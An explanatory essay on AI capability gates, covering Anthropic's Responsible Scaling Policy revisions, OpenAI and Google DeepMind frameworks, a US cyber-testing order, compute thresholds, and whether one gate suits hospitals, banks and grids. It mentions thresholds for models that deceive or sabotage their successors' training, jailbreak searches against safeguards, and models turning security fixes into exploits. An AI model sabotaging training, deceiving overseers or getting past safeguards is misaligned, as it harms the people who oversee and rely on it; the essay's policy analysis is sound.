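# Capability gates for AI: can one safety mechanism work across different sectors?

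## What is a capability gate, and what would it mean for one to work in every sector?

A capability gate is a rule that restricts an AI system, or requires safeguards on it, once the system can do certain things. Someone tests what the system can do, or infers it from something easier to count, and the rule takes effect when the result passes a set level. Several companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models have written such rules for themselves since 2023, and governments have started to write their own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes levels of capability as the most common trigger in the companies' safety frameworks.

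These models are general-purpose. A developer trains one and sells access to it, and buyers may use it in ways the developer never hears about. The developer builds and releases the model upstream, and other organisations use it downstream, in sectors such as medicine, banking, aviation, energy and defence. Each sector has its own regulator, professional duties and typical accidents. An upstream gate that worked in all of them would avoid a great deal of duplicated testing, but such a gate might be impossible.

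Suppose three organisations buy access to the same model. A hospital uses it to advise on drug doses, a bank uses it to approve loans, and an electricity grid operator uses it to plan switching (the order in which control rooms and crews open and close circuits, for instance to route power around a line under repair). Because they all use the same model, one upstream test yields one result for all of them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, already groups such users together. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, including the most capable models where appropriate.

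### The four parts of a gate

A capability gate consists of a measurement, a threshold, a consequence and a gatekeeper. Two gates with the same name and measurement can still differ a lot if they have a different threshold, consequence or gatekeeper.

A capability gate can measure ability directly, through tasks such as finding flaws in software, or use a proxy, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute has a big practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results are available only after development and real-world effects only after release (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). But compute is less accurate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a "very imperfect"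 one, because compute is a step further removed from risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of compute failing to track capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen outside the compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month.

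People also mean different things by "capability". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses on the level at which access to a model would significantly raise someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools that person already has. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework from Singapore, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) mean the actions a system can carry out on its own with its tools, such as running code, changing files or making payments. If capability depends only on the model, a hospital, a bank and a grid operator using the same model all have the same capability, but if it also depends on the model's tools, theirs may differ. For example, a model that can only print a suggested dose can do less than the same model connected to a bank's payment system.

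The threshold is the level at which the rule takes effect. *The California Report* treats it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Such thresholds are common in law outside AI. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and US law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. Most risks rise smoothly while a threshold cuts at a point, so some cases just below the line will always look very much like cases just above it. Many AI thresholds are also harder to apply than a limit on bank assets, because they are defined in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a precise numerical definition for only one of Anthropic's thresholds at the time, the one for automated AI research.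 If a threshold is worded as something like "significantly help" people with basic training to make a weapon, somebody has to judge whether a set of test scores meets it.

The consequence of crossing the threshold is seldom a flat ban. Koessler and colleagues write that a risky activity may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above it and adequate safety measures are in place. Those measures might be tighter security around the model, filters on its answers, or limits on who may use it. A pause is one of the more severe consequences.

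Finally, a gate needs a gatekeeper to measure the model's capability, decide whether it has crossed the line, and enforce the consequence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company mostly decides for itself, while the June 2026 executive order gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The choice of gatekeeper matters because companies have strong incentives to argue, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason to set limits in advance, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much.

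### Rules with other triggers

Many AI rules restrict systems or require safeguards. Capability gates differ from the others in what triggers them.

Many sector rules start from intended use, the purpose for which someone offers a product. In 2016, for example, the US Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device, under conditions that depend on what the software is for. Software intended to analyse a medical image does not qualify for the exemption, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley on the latest guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by another firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that marketing still counts and that exempt software must let clinicians review and understand its recommendations for themselves. So the model's score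 on a test of general ability would not settle whether the hospital's dose adviser is a regulated device.

The European Union's AI Act works in a similar way for most systems. Its four risk tiers are based on intended use and potential harm, and *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) criticizes them for putting a companion robot for a grieving child in the same tier as an algorithm that suggests videos. The Act also contains something much closer to a capability gate, a presumption of "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lawmakers had a reason to want both, because a rule based on purpose requires an identifiable purpose, and a general-purpose system can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes", according to a 2022 definition quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026).

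A rule can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI announced a programme for cybersecurity work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* in February 2026 and added tiers in April. Users who pass more verification get more powerful capabilities, and those in the top tier get a model with fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The model's abilities are the reason for the programme, but access in each case depends on the user's identity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that this fills a gap, because existing capability and compute thresholds cover what developers must do but hardly address who downstream may obtain the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus instead on who the developer is, and propose regulating any company that spends more than a certain amount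 each year on AI research or computing.

The remaining kind of rule applies only after something goes wrong. Aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity all have systems for reporting adverse events, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends one for AI, partly because it lets regulators learn about harms they hadn't thought to list. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the drawback with a hypothetical case in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, and the model's developer might face no consequence at all.

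A capability gate is attractive mainly because it can act before anyone is hurt and before anyone has declared a purpose or knows who the users will be. For the same reason, the person operating the gate may know nothing about the hospital, bank or grid where the AI will be used.

### What differs between the hospital, the bank and the grid

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. In the hospital, it is a wrong dose. In the bank, it might be a pattern of reckless lending or unfair loan refusals. On the grid, it is a switching plan that overloads a line or sends current into one that a crew is repairing. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Capability is one of several factors that affect risk. For deliberate misuse, Koessler and colleagues also mention the number of malicious users, their willingness to act and how well society has prepared.

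Failure cost is the loss when a system or its safeguards fail, including who bears it and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong dose can kill one patient within hours. A bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused, but it may have refused thousands before anyone notices the flaw. A grid operator's bad switching plan can cut off power to others, perhaps including the hospital, who had no say in the operator's choice of software.

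A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Examples include a developer's filter on dangerous answers, a pharmacist who checks the dose, a cap on the loans that a model may approve alone, and a simulation of a switching plan before anyone touches a breaker. The safety architecture is the whole arrangement of measurements, thresholds, safeguards and responsible people, and much of it can lie outside the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates human oversight with hospital radiology. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. A system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer reads patient reports and can also order retraining. An upstream test of the model would not detect any of this oversight.

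The accountability structure determines who decides, who must explain the decision, and who pays or is penalized when harm occurs. It can be badly mismatched with who is able to act. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A night-shift pharmacist who has to sign off on four hundred AI-suggested doses, for example, might not have time to check them properly.

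A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital's safety case would presumably rely on records of dosing errors and on the pharmacist's check, and it would be of little help to the grid operator, even though both use the same model.

"Safe enough" depends on tolerable risk, the level that a regulator or society accepts in return for an activity's benefits. Sectors have no common figure for it. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, the regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These figures are for different events and different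 units of exposure, so working out which industry is stricter takes some work.

### Three versions of the claim

A reasonable standard is that a gate works in a sector if it takes effect before the risk there exceeds what the sector tolerates, and if it does not impose heavy safeguards where the risk is low. The second condition is easy to forget. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

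"One gate for every sector" can mean at least three things, and someone can easily argue for a weaker version and then act on a stronger one. The following sections test all three.

The boldest version of the claim is that one threshold on one test fits every sector. When a model crosses it, hospitals, banks and grid operators all add safeguards. This would be convenient, because a developer could measure the model once and everyone downstream could rely on the result. But the claim is false if the threshold is wrong for even one sector.

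A more modest version uses the same procedure in every sector but lets the thresholds vary. Each sector measures capability, compares it with a threshold, attaches a consequence to crossing it and names a gatekeeper. A hospital's threshold may be very different from a bank's. Aviation and nuclear regulators already work in roughly this way, since both limit the probability of disaster but choose different limits. Koessler and colleagues suggest how AI companies could do something similar, by deciding how much risk is tolerable and working back to the capability that would exceed it. This version fails if, in some sector, no measure of capability tracks the danger closely enough for any threshold to work.

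The mildest version is only the principle that more capable systems need more care. Morgan (2026) argues, in a conceptual paper without experiments, that the intensity of governance must rise with a system's capability and its "operational impact". Khoo and colleagues likewise treat systems with more capabilities as inherently riskier and in need of stricter controls. Few people would object, but the hospital would still not know how much care to take, or what kind. Morgan's principle also depends on the setting, because operational impact varies with where an organisation uses the system. There are also counterexamples to the idea that more capability always calls for more care. A model that knows more pharmacology may well make fewer dosing errors, so a hospital could sensibly check its advice less often than a weaker model's. The developer, however, could have reason to guard the same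 model more closely, in case somebody uses that knowledge to make a poison.

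## How do today's capability gates for AI work?

Three kinds of capability gate are in use. AI companies have written safety policies for their own models, the US government set up a voluntary test of hacking ability in June 2026, and some laws apply once a developer has used more than a certain amount of computation. The company policies came first, and Anthropic's has the longest record of revisions.

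### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name adapted from laboratory biosafety. Each level paired a degree of capability with the safeguards it required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

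The rules also required Anthropic to test its models every three months. The tests had to detect when a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away from the dangerous level. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

These rules proved hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) reported several lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain the tests did not establish the sixfold margin, because nobody at the company could confidently predict how much more compute would take a model past the threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for models of that period. The missing margin still suggests that predicting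 capability from compute will be hard, especially for regulators, who know a developer's models less well than the developer does.

In October 2024, version 2.0 loosened the rules. Anthropic extended the interval between full tests to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new risks or signal danger too early. Instead, its staff had to make the case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards rather than a class of model.

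Anthropic also originally planned to add stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In 2024 it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each tier before reaching the tier below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be excellent at biology but mediocre at running AI experiments, and a single tier number doesn't show that difference.

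Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

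People disagree about how big a retreat this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone who helped to shape the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. The writer concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include its promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks whether the company had benefited from people relying on them. Both accounts can be accurate. A company may follow its own rule for years, but if it can rewrite the rule, the rule gives little protection in a close race, when outsiders would most want it to hold.

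### Arguments in place of tiers

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2. The company now uses the term ASL only for safeguards it already has in place. It found that listing specific controls for future models in advance was "overly rigid", and now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, which would look a lot like a safety case. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, the developer would have to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer may choose how to achieve this.

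This approach can keep up with new attacks and new defences, which a list written in 2023 could not. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge all frontier developers' arguments.

The strong arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. A separate column lists what the company itself plans to do when a model crosses each of four thresholds.

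A model crosses Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 protections. Classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, block dangerous material as the main model writes. Slower monitors check for anything the classifiers missed, and staff and paid outsiders search for "jailbreaks", or ways of getting past the safeguards. Vetted users can get exemptions from some of the filters. The company also protects the model's weights against theft.

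Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic will then extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and will advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most likely threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that could probably withstand most operations by the best-resourced hackers.

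Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on where people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Anthropic's concern is that such systems could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model could meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors, while an identical copy that answers questions for a bank's customers would not. Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold", so even this upstream policy doesn't rely on a model's abilities alone to trigger safeguards. For this threshold, the company mainly plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk.

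The last threshold is for AI that automates research. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons as fields where very fast progress could upset international security, but for now it tests only AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). At this threshold the company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a jailbreak search that outperforms its outside bug hunters.

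### Who declares that a model has crossed the line?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

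AI companies have little to gain from announcing that a model has passed a threshold. An announcement can bring a company expensive security work, outside reviewers and difficult questions from investors that its rivals don't face. Nobody would have to lie to avoid this, because vague thresholds leave room for sincere doubt about whether a model has passed them, and that doubt is likely to favour the company. Anthropic acted despite this incentive in May 2025, when it switched on ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did.

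The research threshold has been harder to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as it was then defined, but said that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. It then redefined the threshold the same month, clarified it in April and revised it again in July.

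The July revision addresses a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace of progress without raising it above normal. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. That definition is reasonable, but Anthropic chose it while its own models were close to the threshold.

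*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's documents, shows how close the company was to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Such an estimate is surely too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

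On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

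Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic told investors that it had already failed once to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders have difficulty checking forecasts. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

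The declaration may also have been easier to make because less depended on it. Under the 2023 policy, a company without the required safeguards would have had to stop. By November 2026 Anthropic had already launched its ambitious security projects, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak-search goal on October 6. One firm new duty is to get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment, but only if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

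Anthropic did slow down later that month. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and describes this as a proactive decision to meet a higher standard. He also writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it doubtful that either condition for a mandatory delay applied. The decision is reassuring, but it gives no reassurance about the company's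 gate, which seems to have required less caution.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracked AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defined two levels for each. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI required safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open entirely new routes, and OpenAI required safeguards during development as well. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group of safety experts made recommendations, and the company's leaders made the final decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system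 without comparable safeguards, a competitive problem that Anthropic later cited.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds, called "critical capability levels", for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, which it defined as systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It added more tentative levels for models that might undermine human control. The company's tests included an early warning that a model was approaching a level. Once a model reached one, the company would review a safety case before releasing it. For the AI research levels, it would also do so before using the model widely in-house.

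The three companies sell similar models to many of the same customers, but their lists differ. All of them included biological weapons and AI research. Only Google DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed cyber, but it is not among the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic restricts hacking through other rules. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for instance, announces new measures to stop people from using its models to break widely used encryption. A hospital or bank that learns that a model is "below threshold" would therefore need to ask which company set the threshold and which capability it covers.

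### A government test of hacking ability

The US government's gate covers only cyber abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until August 1 to develop classified benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI models' advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has passed the threshold and become a "covered frontier model".

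Participation under the order is voluntary. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still in development. If the model qualifies, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public can use the model. An earlier draft of the order asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE, which cites Politico.

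The order does not stop a developer from releasing a covered model, with or without government review. A clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Still, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the order matters more than its voluntary form suggests, because it builds lasting institutions and marks the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. A developer that hopes for government contracts might also hesitate to refuse a review.

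The company policies mostly respond to a dangerous ability by limiting who can use it. When a model crosses this threshold, officials instead want some people to get it sooner, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. Early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, so a rural hospital or local utility might get a covered model's help because the model is so good at hacking. That help could be very useful to the hospital's computer department, but the model's hacking skill doesn't show whether the hospital should let it advise on drug doses. Because the benchmarks are classified, the hospital also could not look up which tasks the model passed or failed.

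### Counting computation

A compute threshold can be applied without testing a model's abilities. Developers usually estimate training compute as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. The 6 comes from the work done for each token, which is about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

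An outsider can check the figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer uses 16,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and keeps them 40% busy for 65 days. Multiplying these also gives about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Being easy to check is a large part of compute's appeal, along with being available before training starts. Large training runs are difficult to hide because they leave records in chip orders and electricity bills. A compute threshold also doesn't require agreement on what a dangerous ability is or how to test for it, and it spares small companies, which cannot afford such runs.

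Our example would exceed the European Union's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but not the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. It requires large developers above its threshold to publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The compute threshold therefore mostly determines which companies need a capability gate, and those companies design the gate themselves.

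A fixed amount of compute produces more capable models each year. At the threefold annual gain in efficiency in Anthropic's illustration, a developer who needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach some level of ability would need a third of that after one year and a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, after two. After three years, the same ability would take less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below even the European threshold. Lawmakers could lower the threshold over time, but it would then cover more developers, including some whose models are well behind the frontier.

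Efficiency is only one reason a training-compute threshold can misjudge a model's capability. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the compute. OpenAI's o1-mini showed how far skill can diverge from size. Users can also get more from a finished model by giving it more time to reason, running many copies together or connecting it to tools, none of which changes its training compute. A developer can also use a great deal of compute on a training run that goes badly. Under the threshold, the disappointing result would count as more dangerous than a better model trained with less compute.

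Anthropic's 2024 rules used compute for a more modest purpose, which was to decide when to test a model again. A fourfold increase in effective compute triggered new tests, as did six months of improvements made after training. The tests then determined whether the model needed more safeguards. When compute is used this way, an error leads to an unnecessary or late test rather than a wrong decision about the safeguards themselves.

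### Which dangers each gate covers

The table shows what can trigger each gate. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| What the gate measures | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | US order, June 2026 | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
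| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not directly |
| Sabotage or escape from human control | Yes | Under study | Tentative levels | No | Not directly |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | Not directly |
| Errors in ordinary work, such as dosing or lending | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row reflects the scale of harm these policies were written to address. Anthropic wrote its policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. A wrong dose that kills one patient falls far below both thresholds. So does a lending model that rejects ten thousand creditworthy families, unless the losses spread through the whole financial system.

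Anthropic covers uses in hospitals and banks through its Usage Policy, the terms that customers accept. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for when its model Claude takes physical actions on its own. These requirements and controls apply to weak and strong models alike, as do the sector rules that start from intended use.

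Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models. One gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, the other once in 200. Neither can help anyone build a weapon, neither is much good at hacking or AI research, and both took the same amount of computation to train. Every gate in the table would let both through. The hospital could find the difference only by testing them on prescriptions like its own.

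## What must be true for one gate to serve every sector?

None of today's gates would keep the worse dosing model out of the hospital, but one with a wider range of tests might. The case for trying to build such a gate is strong, but it depends on six premises, some much shakier than others.

### The case for a general gate

Many sectors now use the same models, and a model's skills often improve together. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once, with gains in all of them. A hospital, a bank and a grid operator using such a model would all want to know whether it can help someone break into their computers. The developer could answer this for all three with one good set of tests,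 which would help most where a sector's regulator lacks the staff to run its own.

The developer can also act earlier than anyone downstream, and in ways they cannot. It can leave material out of the training data, delay a release, or filter every customer's requests. A bank that buys access can at most decline to use the model, which doesn't stop other customers from using it.

Dangerous abilities also don't depend on what a customer says the model is for. Someone who opens an account to write pharmacy software can ask about toxins as easily as anyone else. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models can pose threats through their abilities "regardless of intended use", and that some of these threats can arise during training, before any sector uses the model. Similarly, under the rules in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model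 (MAIAM)*, a developer's declared purpose can move a system into a stricter tier, but never into a looser one than its capability requires.

Finally, sector rules leave gaps. Unlike a hospital or a bank, a man who grows bacteria in his garage may have no regulator. The developer's filter still applies to him if he uses the developer's model.

### Six premises

These advantages justify a general gate only if it also works in each sector. For that, a defender needs some or all of the following premises:

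1. Developers or regulators can measure capability on a scale that means the same thing everywhere.
2. More capability brings more risk.
3. The gate covers the systems that people actually use.
4. Failure costs are similar enough across sectors for one threshold to suit them all.
5. The same safeguards work in each setting.
6. Someone has the authority and knowledge to enforce the gate.

If all six premises were true, a score above the threshold would mean too much risk in the hospital, the bank and the control room, and the same response would deal with it in all three. But not all three versions of "one gate for every sector" need all six premises.

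| Premise | One threshold on one test | Same procedure, separate thresholds | More care for more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common scale | Needed | Not needed, if each sector has a measure that tracks its own danger | Needed only to rank systems roughly |
| 2. More capability, more risk | Needed in every sector | Needed within each sector, for the ability it measures | Needed |
| 3. Coverage | Needed for the single gate | Needed for each sector's gate | Not needed |
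| 4. Similar failure costs | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 5. Same safeguards | Needed if the gate prescribes them | Not needed | Not needed |
| 6. Enforcement | Needed from one gatekeeper | Needed from one gatekeeper per sector | Not needed |

The argument is much easier to make if each sector has its own threshold. A hospital regulator could use a test of dosing and a bank regulator a test of lending, and nobody would have to compare the scores or agree on how serious a mistake is. The mildest version of the argument barely needs a gate, but it still assumes that more capability brings more risk.

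### Does more capability bring more risk?

Risk usually rises with capability when the harm comes from misuse. A person who wants to hurt others can do more with a more capable assistant, and assistants have improved quickly at some relevant tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the hacking tasks models could manage by how long a human would need to do them. That time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026, and since 2024 it had doubled about every 5.7 months.

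Defenders can also use a model's hacking ability. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article calls the benefit to defenders overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a later model in the same series, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. More hacking ability is therefore likely to raise the risk most in places that repair their software slowly, such as a hospital with old scanners, and less in a bank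 with a large security team.

Errors are different because they often come from a lack of ability. Suppose a dosing model reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms. The child weighs 20 kilograms, so a weight-based dose would be 2.2 times the correct dose. A weak model may also overlook a kidney test or not know that two drugs interact. At the bank, such a model may count the same income twice or miss a debt on page 40 of a scanned file. These are failures of reading, knowledge and arithmetic, and a more capable model should make fewer of them.

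A single upgrade can increase the risk of misuse while reducing errors. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the score rose from 33.3% to 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that the stress test uses deliberately difficult prompts, so the model's everyday error rate should be lower, and neither test involves doses or loans. Still, a capability threshold set between the two models would put extra safeguards on the one that makes fewer false claims. That would suit a company worried about hackers, but not a hospital worried about false statements in its patients' records.

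Some errors don't become less common as models become more capable. If a bank asks a model to predict what its loan officers would have decided, and those officers used to refuse some groups unfairly, a more capable model may reproduce that unfairness more accurately. It might infer an applicant's group from their postcode and job, even if the bank had removed that information from the form. Missing information is also a problem, since even a very capable model can't account for an allergy that nobody recorded.

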